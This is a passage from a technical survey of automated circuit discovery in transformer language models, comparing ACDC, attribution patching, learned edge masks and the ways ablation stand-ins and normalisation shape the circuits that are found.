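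Weight size is a poor guide to the flow of information because the signal also depends on the input. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 50 contributes 5 to the next sum, while a weight of 2 on an input of 0.5 contributes 1. Weight size also gives the same ranking for every task, so it can't identify the parts that serve a particular one. In the test on yes-or-no questions described above, ranking by weight size preserved no more accuracy than ranking at random. An edge between two components of a transformer has no single weight to rank, since it carries a vector. Researchers looking for circuits therefore measure or estimate how each edge affects the output.

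### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated a search that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), needs a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold $\tau$. It works backwards from the output:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every node's output.
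2. Start with the full graph $H$ and go to the output node.
3. Take one edge $e$ that enters this node and replace its signal with the stored corrupted value. All edges removed earlier stay removed.
4. Delete $e$ permanently if $\text{KL}(H \setminus e) - \text{KL}(H) < \tau$, where both divergences are from the full model. Otherwise restore it.
5. After testing all the edges into this node, move to the next node back, until the input is reached.

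Because the deletions accumulate, ACDC keeps one of the two copying heads. If it tests A first, removing A barely changes the divergence, so ACDC deletes it. B is then the only source of the name, so it stays. If ACDC tests B first, it keeps A instead. Conmy and colleagues usually tested later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones, so the arbitrary numbering of heads can determine which of two equivalent heads appears in the circuit. They report one case where the order changed their results.

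The threshold also limits only the damage from each deletion. With $\tau = 0.001$, 30,000 deletions could in principle raise the divergence by nearly 30, so a circuit needs a separate test after the search.

ACDC's best-known success is on a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable elsewhere. When Conmy and colleagues scored the indirect-object task by logit difference, ACDC missed "negative" heads, which lower the score of the correct name. The intact model uses these heads, but ACDC deletes them because removing them improves the logit difference. When scored by KL divergence, ACDC found the negative heads only at very small thresholds. ACDC also did badly on two tiny transformers with known circuits when the stand-in values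 were corrupted activations, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when they were zeros.

ACDC is also slow because it has to run the model again for every edge. It tests each edge once, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, and a model with millions of edges needs too many runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) overstate the problem in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, where they write that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

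### Edge attribution patching: estimating every effect at once

Syed and colleagues replaced these separate tests with an estimate from calculus. Let $L$ be a score such as the logit difference, $z_u$ the output of node $u$ on the normal prompt, and $\tilde z_u$ its output on the corrupted one. For small changes, the effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is approximately

$$\Delta_{uv} L \approx (\tilde z_u - z_u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial (\text{input of } v)}.$$

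The first factor is how much the signal would change, and the second is how strongly the score responds to a change in $v$'s input. Running the model once on the normal prompt and once on the corrupted prompt gives the first factor for every edge. A single backward pass, the computation that normally supplies gradients for training, gives the derivatives needed for the second. Edge attribution patching (EAP) averages these estimates over the prompts, ranks the edges by absolute value, and keeps the top $k$.

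The method fails if the gradient is zero, so the score can't be KL divergence from the full model. That divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing is ablated, so the intact model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task scores such as the logit difference.

The estimates can also be far from the real effects. Syed and colleagues compared them with the effects of actually corrupting each edge in a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and, judging by the fitted line, were about twice as large as they should be. Even so, EAP did better than ACDC on two of three tasks at recovering edges that researchers had found by hand. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the ranking, which can be good even when the sizes of the effects are wrong.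 However, the Syed and Conmy teams both acknowledge that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard.

A popular variant, EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), averages the derivative over several points between the corrupted and the normal input. To see why this helps, suppose we move a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the normal to the corrupted signal and the score changes by $\lambda^2$. The full change is 1, but the slope at the start is 0, so EAP would give the edge a score of zero. The slopes at $\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 average exactly 1. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable, since its gradient is zero only at the normal end of the path. Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default in *CircuitKIT*, and Makou and colleagues report that it generally does best among automated methods on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery.

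Neither variant solves the problem of the two copying heads. Each estimates the effect of an edge while all the other edges are intact, so A and B may both get low scores and drop out of the circuit, whereas ACDC would have kept one of them.

Some conclusions hold whether we measure the effects of edges or estimate them. One is that the choice of prompts shapes the circuit. In a check that ablated each of GPT-2's edges directly, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that the circuit for indirect objects had a faithfulness of only 0.14 on sequence completion, and the circuit for sequence completion had −0.15 on indirect objects. A circuit found from an equal mixture of prompts scored 0.84 on indirect objects and 0.46 on sequences. EAP and EAP-IG, which estimate the effects, gave the same pattern.

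### Learned masks

A third approach is to choose all the edges together by training the mask. The model's weights stay fixed, and the mask entries $m_i$ are the only numbers that change. In general form, the objective is

$$\min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(x, m)\big] + \lambda \sum_i m_i, \qquad m_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The sum counts the parts that the mask keeps, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. $D$ can be the KL divergence from the full model or the loss on the task's correct answers. The choice affects how the circuit can be interpreted, because KL divergence penalizes departures from the full model even when they correct its mistakes, whereas the task loss rewards those corrections.

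Gradient descent can't train this objective directly, because it works by small adjustments and an entry that must be 0 or 1 can't change by a small amount. One solution is to allow fractions during training. With $m_{uv} = 0.3$, node $v$ receives 30% of the normal signal from $u$ and 70% of the stand-in, and the output changes smoothly as the fraction changes. But a network with thousands of edges at 30% isn't a circuit, so training must also push the entries towards 0 and 1.

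Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, do this with the hard concrete distribution. Like the gates that Voita and colleagues put on attention heads, its values are often exactly 0 or 1 but can also fall between them. For each edge, Edge Pruning trains one number, $\log\alpha$, and at every step draws a random $u$ between 0 and 1. The mask value is then

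$$s = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\right), \qquad m = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The last step stretches $s$ slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess, which is how exact zeros and ones arise. If $\log\alpha = 4$, for example, the mask is exactly 1 in about 92% of draws. In most of the others it lies between 0 and 1, where a small change in $\log\alpha$ changes the output and gradient descent can tell which way to move.

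Instead of a fixed price per edge, Bhaskar and colleagues set a target sparsity $t$ and add the penalty

$$\lambda_1 (t - S) + \lambda_2 (t - S)^2$$

to the KL divergence, where $S$ is the current sparsity. The training raises $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ when the sparsity lags behind the target. On GPT-2, the target rises from zero during the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. Each node also has a mask that can switch off all its outgoing edges together, because training with edge masks alone tended to stall at low sparsity.

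At the end, some mask entries are still fractions and have to be rounded. The procedure averages the entries to decide how many edges to keep, then searches for the cutoff that keeps that number, usually between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding changes the network. With a cutoff of 0.5, an edge at 0.45 is removed and one at 0.55 is switched fully on, so the final score must come from the rounded circuit. For the same reason, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which runs Edge Pruning at several sparsity targets, reports the number of edges left after rounding.

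### How well Edge Pruning works

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 small, using separate prompts for finding and testing the circuits. On an indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 98.8% sparsity that matched the model as well as ACDC's circuit did at 96.8%. That is about 390 edges against 1,040, or over 2.65 times fewer. A separate experiment compared speed at a sparsity of about 96.6%, with each run on one GPU:

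| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows with dataset size because the number of training steps is fixed, and those steps use at most about 96,000 examples. EAP is far quicker on small datasets, but its circuits are much less faithful here. This is consistent with its good results in the comparison with hand-made circuits, which tested whether it recovered known edges rather than whether its circuits reproduced the model's output.

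Bhaskar and colleagues note that choosing between the two names at random gives a KL divergence of about 0.69. ACDC's circuit at 96.6% sparsity does worse, at 0.92. If the figures from the two experiments are comparable, "as faithful as ACDC at 96.8%" is a low standard, and the circuit with 390 edges is also a poor copy of the model. The result of 0.25 at 96.6% is better evidence that learning the mask works. Chen and colleagues also find that methods which optimise the edges jointly tend to do better than those which score them one by one.

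Edge Pruning's largest test was on CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and 3,872,820 edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False and False) or True". When the prompt contained only an instruction, a circuit with 1,041 edges answered 79.25% correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained three solved examples, a circuit with 1,464 edges answered 87.25% correctly, compared with 89.25% for the full model. Both circuits leave out more than 99.96% of the edges. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs, partly because the method stores every node's output separately instead of keeping one running sum.

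The smaller circuit agreed with the full model on only 90% of the answers, so the two differ more often than the 2.75-point loss in accuracy suggests. The two circuits shared 653 edges, from which Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model solves the task by largely the same mechanism under both kinds of prompt. This assumes that each circuit shows how the full model solves the task. The method recovered the right edges in tests on small networks with known programs, but nobody knows the right edges in CodeLlama.

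### Pruning neurons and channels with a step function

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned mask that never takes fractional values. The OpenAI team trained transformers with very few nonzero weights, then pruned them for 20 small Python tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. They pruned nodes instead of edges, but their nodes are much smaller than attention heads: single neurons, single attention channels, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream.

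Each node has a trainable number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1. If $\tau_i$ is positive, the node is on. Otherwise, the node outputs its average activation over the pretraining data. The objective is the task loss plus a penalty for each active node. All the $\tau_i$ start slightly above zero, so nearly every node starts on.

The step from off to on has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so an ordinary gradient would never move $\tau_i$. The algorithm uses the slope of a sigmoid instead during the backward pass. The size penalty then pushes every $\tau_i$ down, while the task loss pushes it up for useful nodes. A node that switched off when its $\tau_i$ crossed zero can switch back on, because the sigmoid's slope isn't zero there. This surrogate gradient is an approximation, but the network runs with a true on-or-off mask at every step.

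After training, the algorithm searches for the smallest number of nodes with which the circuit reaches the target, usually a task loss of 0.15. That number can differ substantially from the number active when training ended. The pruned circuits also tend to be poorly calibrated, meaning their probabilities are too high or too low even when they favour the right answer. Gao and colleagues correct this by fitting a scale and a shift to the final logits, but they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

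The correction can change the reported size of a circuit. Suppose a circuit gives the right one of two tokens a logit 1 higher than the other. That token then has a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31, which misses the target. If we double the logits, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13, which meets it. The circuit still ranks the same token first, but some of its performance now comes from a number that wasn't in the original model.

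The results also depend heavily on the search settings, such as the penalty per node and the learning rate. Gao and colleagues tune eight settings separately for every combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs in 32 rounds of eight. The first rounds usually give poor results, and the last ones give much better results. The tuned method finds much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient does, but it still leaves some nodes that hardly affect the loss. The researchers removed these by hand before interpreting the circuits.

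### A matching output doesn't require a matching route

These objectives don't compare the circuit's internal computation with the full model's, so two masks with the same output and the same number of edges score equally well, even if only one contains the route the model normally uses. The size penalty can even favour the mask without that route. Suppose the model mainly uses a route with three edges, and a circuit with only this route has a KL divergence of 0.02. A circuit with only a little-used alternative has two edges and a divergence of 0.05. With the size penalty, the totals are $0.02 + 3\lambda$ for the main route and $0.05 + 2\lambda$ for the alternative, so the alternative has the lower total whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.03.

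A mask can also create an ability that the network didn't have. Zhang and Papyan describe earlier work showing that a large enough network with random weights contains, with high probability, a subnetwork that performs a task well without any training. All the useful information then comes from choosing which connections to keep, so training a mask is a form of training even though the weights never change.

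Conmy and colleagues tested for this problem by applying several methods to a trained network and to a "reset" version without its learned ability. All the methods matched the trained network's outputs considerably better than the reset network's, so they do detect something the network has learned. But Subnetwork Probing, an earlier form of learned mask, could also partly fit the reset network, especially when it replaced the missing activations with zeros. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that such methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

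Bhaskar and colleagues checked their circuits by removing each kept edge from the circuit and, separately, from the full model. Edges that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were nearly linearly related. Some edges had a small effect on the circuit but none on the full model, perhaps because the circuit lacked backup components. They recommend checking any finding from a circuit on the full model, and warn that even a circuit that reproduces the model's outputs perfectly can misrepresent its computation.

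### The search gives only an upper bound on size

Finding a sufficient circuit with 400 edges doesn't show that the task needs 400, because the search may have missed a smaller circuit. On the indirect-object task, ACDC found a circuit with 1,040 edges. Edge Pruning later matched its faithfulness with 390, which may not be the minimum either.

Zhang and Papyan measured how far pruning can fall short on a problem small enough for a more thorough search. They trained networks with four layers to separate two classes of points along a spiral with straight edges. Their search first tried every combination of layer widths up to 16 neurons and picked the smallest that worked. It then trained networks with different patterns of connections within those widths. They compared the results with nine pruning algorithms in a study of 485,838 experiments:

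| Required accuracy | Fewest nonzero parameters, combinatorial search | Fewest nonzero parameters, best pruning method |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 44 (lottery-ticket procedure) |
| 99.5% | 45 | 61 (gradual magnitude pruning) |

The best pruned networks were therefore 47% and 36% larger than necessary. Many contained dead ends, the disconnected connections that Vysogorets and Kempe had described. Starting with a wider network made most methods worse, even though a wider network contains more possible subnetworks, and at a width of 256 neurons nearly all of them failed. Even when Zhang and Papyan gave the algorithms the best layer widths in advance, only 2 of 18,954 runs matched or beat the combinatorial search.

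Those two runs needed 29 and 40 parameters, so the search hadn't found the smallest networks either. For the 99.5% target there were 266,004,066 candidate patterns, and Zhang and Papyan could try only 63,208 of them. When they repeated the search from the starting weights of their best networks, they found networks with 26 and 38 parameters. The gap between pruning and the minimum may therefore be larger than the table shows.

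These algorithms train the weights along with the mask or after choosing it, so the percentages don't apply to circuits in a fixed model. But the search is still difficult there, and it is unlikely to be easier with 32,491 edges than with a few dozen parameters. An edge that the task doesn't need may survive because the algorithm failed to remove it. This also makes circuit sizes hard to compare. If one task has a circuit of 500 edges and another has one of 1,000, the second task may use more of the model, or the search may have worked less well on it. To make such comparisons fairer, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) gives four methods the same 100 prompts and extracts circuits of a fixed size, but this can't show how small the smallest circuit is.

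## What takes the place of a removed connection, and does it matter?

Each node in a transformer takes the sum of earlier nodes' outputs as its input, so an experimenter who removes a connection has to put some value in its place. That value affects which connections a search can drop and whether the finished circuit works. Researchers disagree about which value is best, largely because they want to remove different kinds of information.

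### What each stand-in leaves behind

Take the prompt "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Anna gave the bill to", and suppose that the output of some attention head is a sum of three parts:

$$z = c + s + d.$$

The part $c$ is the same on every prompt of the task, for example a signal that the next word should be a name. The part $s$ varies between prompts but is the same in a prompt and its corrupted partner, for example a signal that the sentence is about lunch. The part $d$ is whatever the corrupted prompt changes, in this case the name of the right answer. Real activations don't divide this neatly, but the split makes it easier to compare the common kinds of ablation. In the table, a prime marks a value from another prompt and a bar marks an average:

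| Ablation | Stand-in | What still reaches the next node |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing from this head |
| Mean, over the task's prompts | $c + \bar s + \bar d$ | What all the task's prompts have in common |
| Resampled, from a random prompt of the task | $c + s' + d'$ | What all the prompts have in common, plus details of the wrong prompt |
| Counterfactual, from the corrupted partner | $c + s + d'$ | Everything the two prompts share, plus a signal for the wrong answer |

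Counterfactual ablation also goes by the names interchange ablation and activation patching.

Gao and colleagues replace each removed node with its average over their pretraining data, which is Python code of many kinds. Much of what stays constant within one task varies across that data, so these averages contain less of $c$ than averages over the task's own prompts would.

The kind of ablation therefore partly defines the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, illustrate this with indirect object identification. They recommend replacing the removed values with zeros to find a circuit that includes the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next. Averages already indicate that a name comes next, so they recommend using those to find only the part that chooses between the names.

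### Deleting information and inserting it

The usual objection to replacing a connection's value with zero is that zero has no special meaning inside a network. Suppose a node's output always lies between 5 and 7, and later nodes have adapted to that range during training. Replacing a 7 with the average of 6 changes the signal by 1, but replacing it with zero changes it by 7, to a value the later nodes have never received. Senthil Kumar (2026) uses counterfactual values in *Circuit Condensation* for this reason. If zeros damage the output, we can't tell whether the connection mattered or the rest of the network failed on an unfamiliar input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero an arbitrary value, although it uses zeros in its main experiments before repeating them with averages.

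Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a stand-in can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts information that is false or contradicts the rest of the network. If the original value carried the name "Tom" and the resampled one carries "Maria", the model loses "Tom" and also receives a name that isn't in the sentence. A measure of a component's importance should include only the effect of deletion.

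An ablation is called total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input. Zeros, averages and randomly resampled values meet this condition. Counterfactual values don't, because the corrupted prompt is built from the original one and may contain useful information about it. Adding random noise to a signal doesn't either, because some of the original signal remains.

Their own method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least damage. If $M(x; a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with the component fixed at $a$, the stand-in is

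$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\big],$$

where $L$ measures the distance from the full model's output. No other total ablation can do less damage on average. With a random stand-in, the expected loss is an average over the losses of the individual values, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Since $a^*$ contains no information about the input either, Li and Janson attribute all the additional damage from other total ablations to spoofing.

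The value that replaces a component's output can cause most of the measured loss. One study ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time on indirect object identification. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation, which uses the constant that minimizes the loss, was only 33% of the loss from mean ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 11% of the loss from zeros. So if we measure a typical component's importance with zeros, about nine tenths of the measured loss comes from the choice of zero. The ranking of components from zeros was also the least similar to the ranking from counterfactual prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.83 for means and 0.91 for optimal constants.

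Optimal constants are better suited to measuring one component than to finding a circuit. One constant vector for each of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs adds up to about 120,000 trained numbers. These can't carry information about the particular input, but they can shift the remaining components into a state that helps the circuit and that the intact model never enters. Li and Janson train their constants to match the full model. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) instead starts each constant at the component's average and trains it for up to 1,000 steps to lower the loss on the task's text, so its constants can also correct the model's mistakes.

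### What two matched prompts have in common

Counterfactual values keep the network close to its normal state, but they can hide part of a mechanism. Gao and colleagues found an example in a task where a model has to track a variable's type. The variable `current` starts as a set in one version of a program and as a string in the other. When `current` appears again later, the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

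The weight-sparse model uses two attention heads to recall that the variable `current` is a set. The first copies the name `current` to the position of the token `set()`. At the end of the program, the second uses the copied name to find that position and retrieve the variable's type. Without the copied name, the second head couldn't distinguish `current` from other variables.

In this task, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, which varies from pair to pair. If we replace the first head's output with its value on the partner prompt, the replacement contains the same name, so nothing changes. A search based on counterfactual values can therefore drop this head without hurting performance and keep only the parts that distinguish sets from strings. Mean ablation would replace the head's output with an average over many texts, which would lose the name, so the search has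 to keep the head. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with counterfactual values, but the circuits were unsatisfying.

The intact model uses the missing head to reach its answer, so omitting it is a serious error in a map of information flow. When a search with counterfactual values drops an edge, we can conclude only that the circuit doesn't need the edge to transmit the *difference* between the two prompts.

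A corrupted prompt with a different variable name would reveal the missing step, but the experimenter would have to suspect beforehand that the name matters. Li and Janson similarly object that for every new task, someone has to design prompts that differ in the relevant information but match in nearly everything else, which may be impossible for some tasks.

### Averages, random samples and adversarial values

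Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a node's value with its average. They concede that this is "strictly weaker" than causal scrubbing, a testing procedure from 2022 that requires that an irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text without affecting the result. They also concede that their circuits don't fully pass this stricter test, which was much harder to satisfy in their early experiments.

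Suppose a circuit favours the right answer by a logit difference of 2, and a removed node would add either 3 or −3, depending on the text. The node's average is 0, so with mean ablation the difference is always 2 and the circuit is always right. With resampling, the difference is either 5 or −1, and the circuit is wrong half the time. On Li and Janson's account, these extra errors are spoofing and do not measure how much the model needs the node's information. Under causal scrubbing, the same errors refute the claim that the node is irrelevant. Mean ablation is therefore better for measuring what a node contributes, and resampling is better for checking that the circuit works regardless of what the node does.

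The developers of causal scrubbing object that replacing a node's value with its average can push a network outside its normal range, affect its performance unpredictably, and remove variation that it needs. Gao and colleagues reply that an abnormal value matters only if the circuit depends on the removed node, and that it should then hurt performance much more often than help it. Unpredictable effects would therefore usually make circuits look worse, and are unlikely to exaggerate how interpretable the model is. As a partial safeguard against the loss of needed variation, Gao and colleagues also ablate the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact, which ruins the model's performance on the task.

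The reply about abnormal values is convincing for a mask chosen at random but less so for one found by a search. If abnormal values help in one mask out of 10,000, a random mask will almost never benefit. But a search that compares thousands of masks and keeps the best is likely to find some of these exceptions. For this reason, some researchers prefer to ablate random or adversarially chosen subsets of the removed nodes.

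Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that replacing a node's output with zero or an average shifts the activations, so a search may find nodes that compensate for the shift rather than the mechanism the model normally uses. They prefer counterfactual values, taken from a corrupted prompt, which they call "actively adversarial". For the prompt "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", the corrupted version gives the starting year as 1901. Unlike nodes set to zero, the removed nodes then work against the circuit by behaving as if almost any end year were acceptable, and the circuit must still prefer years after 1950.

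But counterfactual values are adversarial only about what the corrupted prompt changes. For everything the two prompts share, they are the most lenient replacement, because they supply exactly the values the intact model would have had. In Gao and colleagues' example, they mislead the circuit about whether the variable is a set or a string but supply the variable's correct name. Neither side's argument refutes the other's, because one concerns $d$ and the other concerns $s$.

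### Circuits that have to work alone

Some researchers want a circuit to do the task with no help from the removed parts. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that only replacing a part with zeros removes it completely, and that patched values often retain traces of the original input. Their method, DiscoGP, learns a mask over edges, and optionally over weights, and replaces everything it removes with zeros. Chen and colleagues call the result a sheaf if it contributes causally to the task in the full model and can also perform the task on its own.

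Yu and colleagues compared the normal signal on each edge of GPT-2 small with the value that patching replaces it with. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. On indirect object identification, the average similarity was 0.996 when the replacement was a counterfactual value, 0.943 when it was an average, and 0.597 when it came from a completely different sentence. They infer that edges "removed" by patching may still carry a lot of task-related information.

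A high cosine similarity between an edge's signals on two prompts shows that most of the signal is the same in both, as the experimenter intended, but it doesn't show whether the part that differs helps with the task. Suppose an edge carries two numbers. The first is always 20, and the second is 1 if the answer is Tom and −1 if it is Anna. The vectors (20, 1) and (20, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although the information about the answer is reversed.

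In a more direct test, Yu and colleagues ran ACDC on the same task, kept the 2.45% of edges it selected, and set the others to zero. The resulting circuit chose the right name 51.6% of the time, about as often as guessing would. DiscoGP, which set removed edges to zero during its search, found a circuit with 2.97% of the edges that chose the right name every time.

So the ACDC circuit can't work alone. Yu and colleagues conclude that it lacks essential parts, and note that their own circuit keeps all the MLPs and more heads in the early layers. But when ACDC selected its edges, the removed edges still supplied everything the two prompts had in common, so it could discard an edge that only signaled that a name comes next. If some of the removed edges carry such constant information, we should expect the circuit to fail when they are set to zero. That failure doesn't show whether ACDC was right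 about the edges that distinguish the two names.

Miller and colleagues could separate these possibilities in a tiny transformer whose program they knew. At each position in a text, this model outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". It uses the edge from the input to the second layer's attention head only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in every text, so resampling leaves them unchanged and the edge looks unnecessary. The edge looks essential when its values are replaced with zeros, because this removes the position information.

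This explains a puzzling result from Conmy and colleagues, whose algorithm, ACDC, did badly on two such models when it replaced removed connections with corrupted activations (resampling). They had compared its circuits with the edges needed when removed connections are replaced with zeros, which differ from the edges needed under resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the edges needed under resampling for the comparison, ACDC and two other methods adapted to work on edges recovered the circuits perfectly.

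### How far the scores move

In trained language models, where the correct circuit is unknown, the choice of method can change how a circuit is judged. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that each had tested its circuits differently. They then retested the best-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which earlier researchers had found by hand. The original test replaced nodes outside the circuit with averages and treated each token position separately, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

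| Change to the test | Effect on the share recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled values instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at all positions, including those the circuit uses only in part | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Substantially higher |

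Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The combination closest to the original researchers' hypothesis, which used edges and separate token positions, had a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that such scores would have made those researchers much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

The number of prompts may have this effect because an average over only a few prompts still contains traces of the particular names in them, which makes it partly a resampled value. If the names vary independently, the leftover variation shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, to about 38% of its original size for seven prompts and 10% for a hundred.

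The order of averaging matters because the full model's logit difference is small on some prompts. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 80%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The order of averaging is unrelated to ablation, but it can change a score as much as using a different replacement for the removed connections.

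Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their exact procedure whenever they report such a score. In later papers, Makou and colleagues note that searching with a different stand-in may lead to a different circuit for the same model and task, and Senthil Kumar adds that the circuit changes with the score, the prompts and the method of estimating each edge's effect.

### Normalisation can amplify a weak signal

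Even if the stand-ins contain no information about the task, they can help a circuit by making the residual stream smaller. A transformer normalises the stream before a component reads it, essentially by dividing the vector by its length. If pruning removes most of the vector, the division enlarges what remains.

Suppose ten nodes each write 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 1, and other nodes write an unrelated signal of size 10 at right angles to it. After normalisation, the right direction has a share of

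$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.0995.$$

Now keep only one of the ten nodes, and let the unrelated signal shrink to 0.5. The share becomes

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.196.$$

The signal for the right answer is twice as strong as before, although only a tenth of the writing is left. We can prevent this by freezing the normalisation, which means dividing by the vector's length in the intact model. The share is then $0.1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.00995$, a tenth of the original value, as it should be.

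Freezing the normalisation can change whether a circuit passes a test. Suppose the final layer multiplies the share by 30 to get the logit difference between two possible answers. The full model then gives the right answer a probability of 95%, and a one-node circuit gives it 99.7%. With the normalisation frozen, the same circuit gives it only 57%. Gao and colleagues' usual target, a loss of 0.15, corresponds to about 86%. To reach it, the circuit needs only one node if the normalisation can adjust, but seven of the ten if it can't.

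The effect should be strongest with zeros, which shrink the stream the most. Averages shrink it less because they keep the constant part of each signal and remove only the variation around it. Values from a single corrupted prompt should leave the stream's length almost unchanged. The effect weakens the case for zeros as the strictest test, since a circuit that works when everything else is zeroed may do so partly because normalisation has amplified it.

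An early 2026 replication of Gao and colleagues' experiments fits this account. It used weight-sparse models trained on simple stories and three small tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss. On the pronoun task, circuits had about ten nodes with zero ablation and around 100 with mean ablation. The researcher therefore used zero ablation for the remaining experiments, but later concluded that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. Some of the small circuits contained nodes that had changed their role, and pruning could also produce a circuit for a nonsense task.

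The replication also found that the residual stream before the last normalisation was smaller in the pruned models than in the originals. When the researcher saved the intact model's normalisation scales on each batch of text and used them in the pruned model, much larger circuits were needed to reach the same loss. The earlier circuits were therefore compact partly because of the rescaling during normalisation.

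Larger circuits weren't always better. In a test of generalisation, the models had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should match the gender of the first name. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. This shortcut always fails when both names have the same gender. Freezing the normalisation improved results on those same-gender sentences for a model with 3,072 residual channels but worsened them for one with 1,024. The researcher tuned the search settings once for each model and task and reused them in 100 runs, so lucky or unlucky settings might explain the difference.

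If zeros have removed most of the stream, freezing also gives later components a much weaker input than they ever receive in normal use, because it divides by the old length. And it can't prevent amplification if the experimenter rescales the final logits, as Gao and colleagues do. In the example with ten nodes, multiplying the logits by ten would raise the frozen circuit's probability from 57% back to 95%, with nine of the ten nodes still missing.

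## What can be learned from models trained or retrained to have few connections?

Every way of replacing a removed connection can distort the result, because the rest of the model learned to work with that connection in place. Some researchers avoid much of this problem by retraining ordinary language models to use few attention edges, or by training new models in which nearly all the weights are zero. The surviving connections then belong to a working model instead of a damaged one, but that model may differ from the one we wanted to explain.

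### Closing attention edges by retraining

An ordinary attention head gives some weight to every position it may read from. Penalising the sum of these weights would achieve nothing, because the weights for each reading position always add up to 1. Even if some other penalty pushed a weight close to zero, a little information would still get through. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the revised version of the sparse attention paper discussed earlier, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) therefore put a gate on every attention edge.

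When position $i$ reads from position $j$, the head compares a query vector $q_i$ with a key vector $k_j$. The gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 (open) with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$ and otherwise 0 (closed), where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The head's output at position $i$ is then

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}\;v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector that the head copies from position $j$, and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The fraction is the ordinary attention weight, so a head with all its gates open works exactly as before. Retraining can therefore start from the original weights. Some gates close at random at the start, but the models soon recover.

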